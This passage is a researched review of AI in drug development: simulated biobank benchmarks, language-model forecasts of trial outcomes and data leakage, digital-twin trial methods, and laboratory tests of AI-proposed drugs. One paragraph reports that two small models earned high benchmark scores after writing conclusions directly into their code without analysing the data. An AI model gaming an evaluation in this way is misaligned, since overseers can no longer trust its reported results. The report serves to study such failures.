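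One entry, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), tested how far developers can improve a proxy when true results are scarce. AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code, ran 4,550 experiments over 34 days. The organisers allowed only two official scores a day, so the agents built a proxy score. Its first version had a correlation of only 0.24 with the official score. The agents raised this to about 0.8 by revising the proxy whenever the two scores disagreed, and their official score rose from 0.10 to 0.23. This took 47 official results, far more than a drug developer could get from patients in 34 days.

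Even an accurate virtual cell would not by itself find a drug target. The developer starts with the change they want and has to work out which gene to disturb, which is the reverse of the usual prediction task. *How Far Can Linear Go?* describes a benchmark on which three models built for the usual task performed close to chance at the reverse one. General-purpose language models may be more helpful here. The biotechnology company Genentech (2026) tested AI systems on 1,920 laboratory screens, asking them to rank genes by their effect on a trait of the cell. General-purpose models outperformed those built for biology, but all fell far short of the best score the company estimated was possible.

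### Finding the causes of disease in an invented population

Researchers also look for drug targets in biobanks, which hold genetic data and health records from large numbers of volunteers. For most proteins, nobody knows whether changing them would alter a disease, so there is no answer key for grading the targets an AI system proposes. In *DrugTargetWorld*, Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating 20 artificial biobanks, called worlds, with 54,000 people in each. They wrote the causes of a heart disease into each world, then asked AI agents to find those causes.

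Each world contains genetic data, measurements of 2,941 proteins, health records, deaths, and raw heart scans for 10,800 people. In 19 worlds, between two and six proteins drive the disease, and in the other, none does. The proteins have meaningless labels, so an agent cannot look up the answer in published research. The data do not include the true severity of anyone's disease, so the agent must first work out how to measure it. It then names the driver proteins and states whether a drug should block or boost each one. It also lists the proteins it rejected, with reasons.

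The authors planted nine biases that can make the data misleading.

| Planted bias | How it misleads | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Body mass index raises both a harmless protein and the severity of disease | 18 |
| Reverse causation | The disease raises the protein | 14 |
| Selection | Severe disease and a harmless protein both make a scan more likely, which links them among people with scans | 12 |
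| Shared gene variant | One variant controls both a driver and a harmless protein | 6 |
| Scanner differences | Images vary by site, and so does ancestry, so some gene variants seem to affect the heart | 20 |
| Effects of exercise | Exercise changes the heart's volume without causing disease | 20 |
| Pleiotropy | The variant that controls a protein also affects the disease by another route | 8 |
| Harmful surrogate | A protein improves the scans but raises cardiac deaths | 20 |
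| Mixed units | One site reports a protein on a different scale | 5 |

Nine models each worked through all 20 worlds with three budgets, making 540 episodes. An agent had up to 30 turns, each with at most one program. With no budget, it could only analyse the data. With $450,000 or $2 million of simulated money, it could also buy simulated experiments. A cell test cost $150,000 and measured a protein's immediate effect. A knockdown, which suppresses the protein in a living body, cost $400,000 and measured the effect over five years.

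The agents could earn up to 100 points. Thirty were for finding the drivers without false alarms, 25 for making claims no stronger than the evidence, 20 for getting the direction of treatment right, 15 for identifying the decoys, and 10 for measuring the disease well. An agent lost 30 points if it recommended the harmful surrogate as a target that would improve survival.

Anthropic's Opus 5 averaged 39.98 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 35.38, the two best results. Both companies have since released stronger models. The nine agents averaged 14.1 points overall, and more than half the episodes scored zero. The two leaders each found 64% of the drivers. They mostly relied on Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited gene variants to estimate a protein's effect. They were much worse at explaining why other proteins were decoys, and no agent averaged more than 2.87 of the 15 points available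 for this.

The gap between the two leaders came mainly from how well they measured the disease, and it may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval (−0.26 to 9.45 points) includes zero. There is no proper human comparison. In two trial episodes, investigators directing a language model scored 37.5 and 81.67, but the episode with the higher score did not follow the standard protocol.

### The harmful protein and the delayed effects

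Opus 5 nominated the harmful surrogate protein as a driver of disease in 44 of its 60 episodes. In 30 of those, it warned that improving the disease measure through this protein would worsen survival. GPT-5.6 Sol nominated it in 25 episodes and gave the same warning in 16 of them. Two weaker models, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, called the protein beneficial every time they nominated it.

The warnings show that the leading agents often compared the scans with the deaths. The agents were still wrong to list the protein as a driver, because it changes how the heart looks on a scan without changing the underlying disease. Opus 5 also nominated it without a warning in 14 episodes, nearly a quarter of the total. A company that acted on one of those nominations could develop a drug that kills patients despite encouraging scan results. The simulation's data already include the deaths, but with a new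 drug, deaths might not become visible until a long trial had finished.

Fifteen worlds also included a driver whose effect appears mainly over five years. Each of these drivers was paired with a harmless protein that tracks the later disease, so the biobank data alone could not show which of the two was the cause. The cheaper cell test could not detect the delayed effect, but a knockdown could. The agents bought 413 experiments in total, most of them knockdowns, but none tested a delayed driver or its paired protein. Only one of the 405 episodes in those worlds nominated the delayed driver.

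The agents did better where a driver and a harmless protein shared a gene variant. In those worlds, the two leading agents tested the true driver in 14 of the 24 episodes with a budget. Lack of money does not explain the difference. With $2 million, the leading agents spent more than 90% of the budget, but their average scores were less than 0.2 points higher than with no budget. About half of their experiments tested true drivers, but they found no larger a share of the drivers than they had without experiments. Margolis and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors involved proteins the agents had never considered.

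The result on delayed effects is less certain because a programming error gave the follow-up scans the wrong heart shape in 14 worlds, including 9 of the 15 with delayed effects. Follow-up scans were already scarce, since only a fifth of participants returned for a second visit, so the agents may have had little chance of noticing some of the drivers with delayed effects. But they also missed these drivers in the six delayed-effect worlds without the error.

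### What simulated worlds can and cannot test

The main advantage of a simulated world is that the people who build it know the right answer. They can tell which step of an analysis went wrong and catch an agent that reaches a confident but false conclusion. They can also generate as many new worlds as they like and use the scores to train agents, as developers have used automatic checks to train AI in mathematics and programming. Five years of simulated follow-up takes almost no time. This gives target discovery something like the rapid feedback that, in Daphne Koller's comparison, programmers get from a compiler.

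The disadvantage of a simulated world is that it contains only the causes and traps its designers wrote into it. DrugTargetWorld uses mostly linear relationships, with effect sizes its designers chose. It matches some features, such as the distribution of scan measurements, to a real study of heart disease, but its causal structure is invented. Each world also contains only one disease. An agent could earn full marks for a target even if a drug against it would damage the liver in real people.

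Training makes this limitation more serious, because an agent may learn the quirks of the simulator. Margolis and colleagues report that, in their own system, a knockdown returns exactly zero for every non-driver protein except the harmful surrogate. Real experiments are never that clear, so an agent trained on these worlds could learn to trust a single result far too much. The scoring can also reward a correct answer reached by poor reasoning. Two small models each earned 75 points in an episode after only looking for correlations, and they had written some of their conclusions directly into the code without analysing the data.

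For these reasons, a low score in a simulated world is more informative than a high one. An agent that falls for a planted bias in simplified data will probably also fall for it in a real biobank, where the same bias is harder to detect. An agent that avoids all nine biases may still fall for one that nobody thought to include.

Two proposed tests would check whether skills learned in simulation carry over to real data. In the first, researchers would add known protein effects to a real biobank and count how many the agents recover, much as astronomers tested their software by adding artificial planet signals to data from the Kepler space telescope. This would preserve the complexity of the real data, but the researchers would still be choosing the effects. In the second, agents would search existing biobanks for causal relationships that experiments confirmed only after the agents' training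 data ended. This would test them on causes that nobody had inserted into the data, but only on the few questions that experiments have recently answered.

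## AI forecasts of trial results and simulated patients

Some developers use AI to predict a trial's outcome before they run it. According to the Reuters report *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), the drug industry spends about $140 billion a year on testing in humans, and some AI simulations take a month or less. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the trial simulation company QuantHealth, argues that the industry should ask how to run fewer trials that are going to fail, as well as how to run them faster.

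There are two main methods for predicting a trial's result. The first gives a model the trial's design, including the disease, the drug, who may enrol and what the investigators will measure, and asks how likely the trial is to succeed. The second builds virtual patients who meet the trial's entry criteria and simulates the drug's action in each of them. Simulating the same patient with and without the drug gives the individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), which no one can observe in a real person. But as in DrugTargetWorld, that effect depends on the causal relationships the designers built into the simulation.

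### Forecasts from a trial's design

Developers can use thousands of finished trials to test a model that makes forecasts from trial designs, but a high score can be misleading. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, audited four large language models on 675 Phase 3 cancer trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry. Each model saw a trial's main design features but not its title or registry number, and gave a probability that the trial would finish rather than stop early. About three-quarters of the trials had finished. Fezzi scored the forecasts by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random completed trial a higher probability than a random stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.923.

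Part of the skill on such tests comes from a leak in the data. Once a trial has finished, its enrolment figure in the registry is the number of patients who actually joined, not the number planned, so it is low if the trial stopped halfway. The median stopped trial had enrolled 47% of the planned number, and the median completed trial 102%. Ranking the trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone gives an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.716 for a conventional machine-learning model (a set of decision trees) trained on all the fields. Planned enrolment, the only enrolment figure available before a trial starts, scored 0.455, no better than guessing.

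The language models' scores fell little when Fezzi withheld enrolment, but their training data had included many of these trials. Given only the design, the models returned the exact eight-digit registry number, which can't be guessed from a design, for 43% to 69% of the trials. When Fezzi gave them only the number and title and prompted them to use recall, they forecast about as well as they had from the design. A high score on past trials is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast new ones.

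Researchers often test models on trials with recently posted results to rule out memory. Fezzi shows that this fails because sponsors typically post results a year after a trial ends, so a trial with new results may have an old outcome. All 675 trials had finished collecting data on their main outcome before Claude's training data ended. Comparison with a model that cannot remember anything, such as the decision trees, does not solve the problem either. The trees scored much worse on the newest trials because the leak had weakened, not because those trials were harder to forecast. The leak weakened because the stopped trials in that group had run longer and enrolled more patients before they stopped.

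A fairer test uses trials that ended after a model's training cutoff. Fezzi found 136 trials whose status became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff, and every language model did worse on them.

| Forecaster | Trials named exactly | AUC, 675 past trials | AUC, past trials without enrolment | AUC, 136 later trials without enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
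| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43% | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46% | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.574 |
| Decision trees | – | 0.716 | 0.556 | 0.566 |

Only Claude and GPT-5.5 did clearly better than chance. Claude's training data run to June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials. Memory does not seem to explain its lead over GPT-5.5, which was only 0.01 on those 93 trials but 0.24 on the 43 that neither model could have seen. The 0.24 is very uncertain, because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped. Some of the 136 outcomes may also have been knowable earlier, since 27 of the trials had finished collecting their main data before 2024.

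An AUC of 0.72 is useful but modest. Suppose a company plans 100 trials, 26 of which would stop early, and cancels the 25 with the lowest forecast chance of completion. If the scores follow bell curves, about 12 of the cancelled trials would have stopped early and 13 would have been completed. Of 25 trials cancelled at random, six or seven would have stopped early.

### Completion is not efficacy

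Even a perfect score in this audit would not show that a model can predict which drugs work. A trial counts as completed if it runs to its planned end, even if it finds that the drug does nothing, and a trial of a good drug counts as stopped if the sponsor runs out of money. Fezzi sorted the reasons sponsors gave for stopping 434 trials in the wider dataset.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stopped trials |
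|---|---|
| Too few patients enrolled | 28.1% |
| Administration, business or funding | 16.6% |
| Lack of efficacy, or no prospect of showing it | 15.7% |
| Safety | 8.3% |
| Other or unclear | 21.4% |
| No reason recorded | 9.9% |

Fezzi also rescored the forecasts after removing all stopped trials except those whose stated reason for stopping was efficacy. The models ranked the remaining trials about as well as before, but they may have memorized the outcomes because these were past trials. Only one of the nine trials that stopped after July 2026 cited an interim analysis of its results.

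A company deciding whether to fund a trial also needs to know how far to trust the stated probability, which AUC does not measure. All four models underestimated how often trials complete. DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its probabilities were less accurate than giving every trial the historical completion rate. A standard statistical correction largely fixed these problems, but fitting it requires past outcomes. Fezzi knows of no earlier study of trial forecasting that reports whether the probabilities were accurate.

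### Virtual trials with forecasts made in advance

A company can show that its forecasts don't rely on memory of the results by giving them to an outsider before the results exist. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that simulates patients using DNA sequence data, did this in July 2026 by sending Reuters its analyses of several prominent trials. Beasley reported on 7 October that five of the first six forecasts had been correct. A seventh result came on 3 December, when Biogen announced that its drug litifilimab had missed the main goal of both its Phase 3 trials in systemic lupus, the most common form of the disease.

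| Product | BioinvestGPT's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | Insignificant benefit | As forecast |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | As forecast |
| Wainua, a heart drug | Weak benefit | As forecast |
| Ziltivekimab, a heart drug | Failure of its first trial | As forecast |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | As forecast |
| Pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol carrier | Success | No reduction in major heart attacks or strokes |
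| Litifilimab, for systemic lupus | Failure | As forecast |
| Zasocitinib, for two bowel diseases | Failure | Expected by the end of 2026 |

Five correct forecasts out of six is a good start, but coin flips would do at least as well about 11% of the time. Adding the two lupus trials as a single success, since they tested the same drug in the same disease, lowers that chance to about 6%. Reporters are also more likely to write about a company whose forecasts came true. If ten companies each flipped coins for six trials, there would be a 69% chance that at least one got five or more right.

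A coin flip is also a weak baseline. Diana Gallagher of Biogen told Beasley that regulators had approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so an algorithm that relies on past data could be prone to predicting failure. Predicting failure for every lupus drug would also have produced the right forecast for litifilimab in systemic lupus. The del-desiran forecast is more impressive because it went against the prevailing view. Novartis's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed.

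A correct forecast may also rest on the wrong explanation. BioinvestGPT's model rated litifilimab "suboptimal" for the patients in the lupus trials. Biogen reports that the results tended to favour the drug, but says that patients on placebo did better than in its Phase 2 study, which makes a benefit harder to show. The same drug succeeded in a Phase 3 trial in cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin. On pelacarsen, BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model had left out inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. Such explanations are easy to find after a failure, so the corrected model still has to be tested by forecasting the result for the next drug of this kind.

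A convincing record of AI forecasts would need a complete, dated list published before the results, so that nobody could drop the failures. Each forecast would give a probability and define success in advance, for example as meeting the trial's main goal, because a prediction of "weak benefit" leaves too much room for argument. The forecasts would also have to beat simple baselines, such as the usual success rate for the disease or investors' expectations. About 55% of Phase 3 programmes succeed, so a forecaster who always predicts success is right about 55% of the time. It would take about 80 trials to show reliably that a forecaster who is right 70% of the time does better.

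BioinvestGPT made its forecasts in July, and several trials had reported results by early October. By then the sponsors must have paid for most of the work. A forecast made before the first patient enrols could save far more money, but checking it would take as long as the trial.

### Digital twins inside a randomised trial

The case for simulated patients is stronger when they assist a trial than when they replace it. In this setting, a digital twin is a prediction of how a particular participant would fare on placebo, based on measurements taken before treatment starts. The company Unlearn produces these predictions with models trained on data from patients in earlier studies. Its PROCOVA method uses the predictions to reduce statistical noise in a randomised trial.

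The method has three steps, which EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) sets out. (The EMA is the European Medicines Agency.) First, the developer trains a model to predict outcomes without the new treatment. Next, statisticians estimate how many patients the trial needs, given how well the model predicts. Finally, once the trial is over, they fit an equation of the form

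outcome = a + b × treatment + c × predicted outcome + error,

where treatment is 1 for patients who received the drug and 0 for the others, and b is the estimated effect. Much of the variation between patients exists because some were always going to do worse than others. The prediction accounts for part of that variation, so b becomes more precise. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of r, the trial needs roughly 1 − r² times as many patients as it would without adjustment. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them.

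Statisticians have long made such adjustments with simple measurements, like disease severity at the start of the trial, which limits what AI can add. If severity has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, ordinary adjustment already saves 16%, and a model that reaches 0.5 saves only nine percentage points more. The EMA therefore asks developers to justify using the method instead of ordinary adjustment.

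The method's main strength is that a bad model does not bias the result. Suppose a model predicts that patients will lose six points on a memory test over a year, but patients on placebo lose only four. The drug does nothing, so treated patients also lose four. Both groups do two points better than predicted, and the difference between them is correctly zero. The error cancels out because the trial assigned the drug at random and the predictions use only information from before treatment.

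Now suppose that the company drops the placebo group and compares the treated patients with their simulated twins. Treated patients lose four points and the twins lose six, so the useless drug appears to save two points. Enrolling more patients would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. A similar error could have arisen with litifilimab. Placebo patients did better in Phase 3 than in Phase 2, so a simulated control group based on the Phase 2 patients would have made the drug look better than it did against real controls.

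Intermediate designs keep a smaller placebo group and add patients from earlier trials. In its submission to the EMA, Unlearn acknowledges that adding these patients generally increases a trial's power, but argues that the approach cannot strictly control the false-positive rate. Unlearn has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the problem affects any method that relies on past patients resembling present ones.

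### What regulators accept

In September 2022 the EMA accepted Unlearn's method for the main analysis of randomised trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test. Its opinion does not cover outcomes such as whether a patient survives. The agency agreed that the false-positive rate does not depend on how well the model predicts, provided the trial is large enough. It did not endorse any procedure for building the model, because it could not foresee whether good predictions would be possible in every disease. A model may fit its training data too closely, and old data may predict outcomes poorly if standard treatment has changed.

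A trial can still be too small if the company overestimates how well the model's predictions will correlate with patients' outcomes. If it expects a correlation of 0.6, it will enrol 64% of the patients it would need without adjustment. If the true correlation is 0.4, it should have enrolled 84%, and the chance of detecting a real effect falls from 80% to about 69%. The EMA therefore wants developers to allow for this uncertainty and to keep the trial large enough for its other purposes, such as assessing safety. Predictions of outcomes on placebo can't reveal a drug's side effects.

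The FDA has also commented favourably on the method, according to Unlearn. Its broader policy on AI evidence is less settled. In January 2025 the agency published a draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which proposes a seven-step assessment of a model's credibility. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the FDA would judge a model for a specific use and according to its risk, instead of approving it in general. A model that replaces a control group would therefore need much stronger support than one that makes an existing comparison more precise. The draft covers only models that support regulatory decisions about safety, effectiveness or quality, according to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, so it does not cover a company's private use of a forecast to choose its next trial.

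The guidance was still a non-binding draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026). The FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had both left by July, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that it is unclear how quickly the agency's AI plans will proceed. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development, but McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* describes them as high-level and not formal guidance. The FDA has received more than 1,000 submissions with AI components.

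### Which decisions a forecast can support

A modestly accurate forecast, like any cheap but weak proxy, can help a company choose which drugs to test. Forecasts may also help with trial design. Slow enrolment is the most common recorded reason for stopping a trial, and a sponsor who expects it can add hospitals or loosen the entry criteria before the trial starts. But Fezzi compared different trials, not alternative designs for the same trial, so it remains unclear whether language models can tell which of two designs is better.

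A forecast cannot confirm that a drug works, because it contains no new observations of patients. Suppose 55% of drugs entering Phase 3 are effective, and a forecaster correctly classifies 70% of the effective drugs and 70% of the ineffective ones. A favourable forecast raises the probability that a drug works from 55% to 74%. A positive trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate raises it to 95%. A regulator who approved drugs based on forecasts alone would be wrong about one approved drug in four, compared with one in twenty if the regulator relied on trials. Even 74% may be too high, because the forecaster often uses the same Phase 2 results that persuaded the company to continue, so the calculation counts that evidence twice.

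Beca asks whether it is still ethical to enrol patients in a trial that will most likely fail. He expects the answer to be no within a few years, although he says human trials will always be necessary. His argument is strong when a forecast is very reliable and patients would give up a good treatment to take part. Otherwise it would rule out much worthwhile research, since most Phase 2 programmes fail and patients with poorly understood diseases depend on the ones that succeed. Cancelling trials also removes the evidence needed to judge the forecasts, because a company can't find out how often its forecaster wrongly predicts failure without running some of the trials predicted to fail.

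## Evidence from laboratories, animals, genes and single patients

Unlike a forecast, a laboratory experiment provides a new observation of what a drug does to living tissue. Many such experiments take only weeks, so they are often the first physical test of an AI proposal. When one succeeds, the developers may announce that they have "validated" a treatment. In the best-known cases so far, "validated" has meant that a drug changed a measurement in cultured human cells.

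### What AI scientists have validated

Google DeepMind's AI co-scientist is a set of language-model agents that propose hypotheses and suggest experiments to test them. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, it proposed existing drugs and combinations of drugs. Experts chose some of them to test, and these inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), this result supports the claim that selected drugs acted against particular cell lines, but not that the system discovered a new treatment. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may also kill healthy bone marrow cells. The developers agree that the drugs still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to a Nature press release (2026).

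Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, used a more realistic model. They grew organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, from human stem cells and added a signalling protein that causes scarring. The co-scientist proposed three classes of drug that alter how cells package and read their DNA. One of the scientists, Gary Peltz of Stanford, picked two other classes from the literature. Two of the AI's three classes reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and neither of Peltz's did.

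This comparison is very small. A random division of the five classes would have put both successful ones in the group of three 30% of the time. The organoids' negative results may also be wrong. One of Peltz's classes had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, and the organoids contain no immune cells, so a drug that works through the immune system would fail in them.

The co-scientist's most promising suggestion was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that it blocked 91% of the changes in how tightly cells pack their DNA, a damage response that can drive scarring. Another successful drug class blocked only 43% of these changes and still prevented scarring, so the percentage is a poor guide to how well a drug would work. The team added each drug at the same time as the scarring signal. The experiment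 therefore tested prevention, whereas many patients already have extensive scarring when doctors diagnose them.

Robin, an AI system built by the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *Robin*). After reviewing 151 papers, it proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf and digest waste. It then suggested 30 existing drugs, and the team tested the five that Robin ranked highest. One of these, a laboratory compound called Y-27632, worked. In a second round of ten drugs, the best was ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma medicine that blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632.

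The cells spent an hour with the drug and three more with beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Robin had suggested fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were easier to obtain. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analyst working from the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The analyst also subtracted background light, but there was too little of it to explain the gap. Both analyses showed an increase, but a developer deciding whether to pay for a trial would want to know which figure was right.

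Even the larger figure would not show that ripasudil protects anyone's sight. Macular degeneration damages the back of the eye over years, while ripasudil treats conditions at the front. *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases*, a review, notes that getting a lasting, effective dose of such drugs to the back of the eye remains difficult. The idea also had some precedent, because Robin's reading included a paper showing that Y-27632 had the desired effect in cells from human donors. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers told The Scientist that the drug needs further validation before anyone can consider it a viable treatment.

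Later reports describe more laboratory work but no results in patients. A May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in primary human retinal cells, which resemble those in the eye more closely than a long-established cell line does. It also describes a second candidate, KL001, which no person has ever received. Google DeepMind's account of vorinostat from the same month mentions no trial for liver fibrosis.

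### Kosmos against random genes

Robin's team compared the drugs Robin chose with a plain solvent, which can show that a drug has an effect but not that Robin chose better than chance. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested Kosmos, an AI system that alternates between analysing data and searching the literature, against chance. For three of its hypotheses about radiation, they asked how often randomly chosen genes would have fitted the data equally well. The second hypothesis named two genes, so the table has four rows.

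| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly through the protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% | Not supported |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
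| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
| The activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.66% | Uncertain |

The 12-gene signature is the closest of these to a clinical tool. Its concordance, the chance that the higher-scoring of two patients relapses first, was 0.613. That is modest, since guessing would give 0.5, but only about 83 of 5,000 random 12-gene signatures matched it. Its hazard ratio was 2.46, meaning that each extra point on the score went with about two and a half times the rate of relapse, but 37% of the random signatures had an effect at least as large. That comparison is hard to interpret, because a signature whose score barely varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio per point. Random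 signatures can do well because the activity of many genes rises and falls with how fast a tumour's cells divide, so Kosmos may have rediscovered that fast-growing tumours are dangerous.

The other verdicts deserve some caution too. With only four cell lines, even a perfect ranking would arise by chance one time in twelve, so the first claim was almost untestable on those data. CDO1's success is weaker than it looks, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the dataset in which Kosmos had found it, and a fair test needs new cell lines. About 39 of their 10,000 random genes correlated at least as strongly. Because of the winner's curse again, a system that searched all the genes and reported one of the best would pass this test even if every correlation were due to chance.

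### From animals to patients

The usual next step is to test a drug in animals, as the makers of rentosertib did before its first human trial. Ineichen and colleagues (2024), in a review of existing reviews published in PLOS Biology, traced 367 animal-tested treatments for 54 diseases. Half reached any human study, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% were approved. The median times to these three milestones were five, seven and ten years.

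The same review found that positive results in animals and in humans agreed 86% of the time. This is compatible with the 5% figure because it covers only treatments with both kinds of study, and many of the human studies were small and early, the kind that often look promising before a larger trial fails. The 5% figure is also affected by treatments that were still in development or that companies dropped for commercial reasons, so it does not measure only how often animal results fail to hold in humans.

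Hackam and Redelmeier (JAMA, 2006) began with 76 highly cited animal studies from leading journals and checked whether their findings held up in humans. Randomised trials had confirmed 28 of the findings and contradicted 14, and the other 34 had not been tested in such a trial. Only eight of the treatments had been approved. Typical animal findings probably do worse, since these studies were unusually prominent.

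Species differences explain some of the failures. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, at about one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in monkeys. All six developed organ failure. Researchers later found that the human immune cells responsible carry the antibody's target, which the equivalent cells in those monkeys lack. The disease can also differ. Laboratory mice are often young and nearly identical, and researchers give them an artificial version of the disease and treat it immediately.

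Other failures begin with a poor experiment. Scott and colleagues (2008) retested more than 70 drugs in mice with a mutation that causes amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. They used larger groups and balanced them for sex and litter, both of which affect how long these mice live. None of the drugs extended survival, though earlier papers had reported that several were effective. One of those, minocycline, had already gone into a clinical trial, where patients taking it declined about 25% faster than those on placebo.

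Selective publication makes the evidence for treatments look stronger than it should. Sena and colleagues (2010) examined 525 publications on treatments for stroke in animals and found that only ten reported no significant effect. When they corrected statistically for the missing negative results, the average benefit fell from 31.3% to 23.8%. This bias matters particularly for systems like Robin and the co-scientist, which choose drugs by reading published papers, because unpublished failures cannot lower a drug's ranking.

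### Mendelian randomisation

Human genetic studies avoid the species problem, and they avoid much of the wait because the outcomes have already happened. For each gene, a child inherits one of the mother's two copies and one of the father's at random. If one version of a gene produces less of some protein, the people who inherit it are in effect randomly assigned to a lifetime with less of that protein. Mendelian randomisation uses this to estimate what the protein does.

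Researchers begin by finding a variant that changes the level or activity of the protein. They measure the average change for each copy of the variant a person carries. Then, in the same people or in another large group, they measure how much each copy changes the disease. The estimated effect of the protein is a ratio:

effect of the protein = change in disease per copy ÷ change in protein per copy.

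Suppose each copy of a variant lowers a protein by half a unit and blood pressure by 1 mmHg. The ratio is 2, so lowering the protein by a whole unit should lower blood pressure by 2 mmHg.

This calculation rests on three assumptions. The first is that the variant changes the protein, which researchers can check directly. The second is that nothing else influences both who carries the variant and who falls ill. Ancestry can violate this assumption, because a variant may be common in a population that has more of the disease for unrelated reasons, such as diet. The third is that the variant affects the disease only through the protein. This is false if the variant also alters a second protein, or if people tend to inherit it together with a nearby harmful variant. Researchers can look for signs of these problems by comparing several variants, but they cannot prove that there are none. The agents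 that Margolis and colleagues tested could carry out genetic analyses of this kind but did not reliably recognise proteins that looked causal but were not.

The best-known success involves PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL ("bad") cholesterol from the blood. In 2003 Abifadel and colleagues found families with dangerously high cholesterol caused by mutations in the PCSK9 gene. Cohen and colleagues (2006) then studied people with variants of the gene that lower LDL cholesterol. Among Black Americans followed for 15 years, those with a variant that disables one copy of the gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease. White Americans with a milder variant had 15% less LDL cholesterol and 47% less coronary heart disease. In 2017 a randomised trial in 27,564 patients confirmed that evolocumab, an antibody that blocks PCSK9, prevents heart attacks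 and strokes.

The direction of evolocumab's effect matched the genetic evidence, but its size did not. The drug lowered LDL cholesterol by 59%, about twice as much as the stronger variant, yet it reduced cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes by only 20%. This is probably because carriers of the variants had low cholesterol from birth, while the patients in the trial were already ill and took the drug for about two years. The gap could be even wider in other diseases, because a protein that helps to start a disease may play no part in its later progress.

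Genetic evidence also concerns the target, not the molecule. Pfizer developed another antibody against PCSK9, bococizumab, but stopped developing it in 2016 after many patients produced antibodies that weakened the drug's effect. PCSK9 was the right target, but studies of human genes could not have revealed this problem with the molecule.

### How much genetic support adds

PCSK9 is an outlier, according to the review *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*. Counting all the programmes gives a fairer picture. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) compared drug mechanisms with and without human genetic support, meaning evidence that links the target's gene to the disease or a similar one. Those with support were 2.6 times as likely to go from Phase 1 to launch.

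That is a large advantage for something a researcher can look up in an afternoon, but the base rate of success is low. If one in fifteen unsupported programmes succeeds, about one in six supported ones does. Genetic support therefore multiplies the odds by about three, compared with 16 for the positive study in the earlier example.

The quality of the genetic evidence matters more than the size of the genetic effect. Minikel and colleagues found that the advantage of genetic support grew with confidence in which gene was responsible but hardly depended on how strongly the variant affected the disease, plausibly because a drug can change a protein far more than a common variant does. King and colleagues (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that support from OMIM, a catalogue of mostly single-gene disorders, predicted success markedly better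 than support from genome-wide association studies, which scan the DNA of many people for common variants. These scans often identify a stretch of DNA containing several genes without showing which one matters.

Consistent with this pattern, *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.73).

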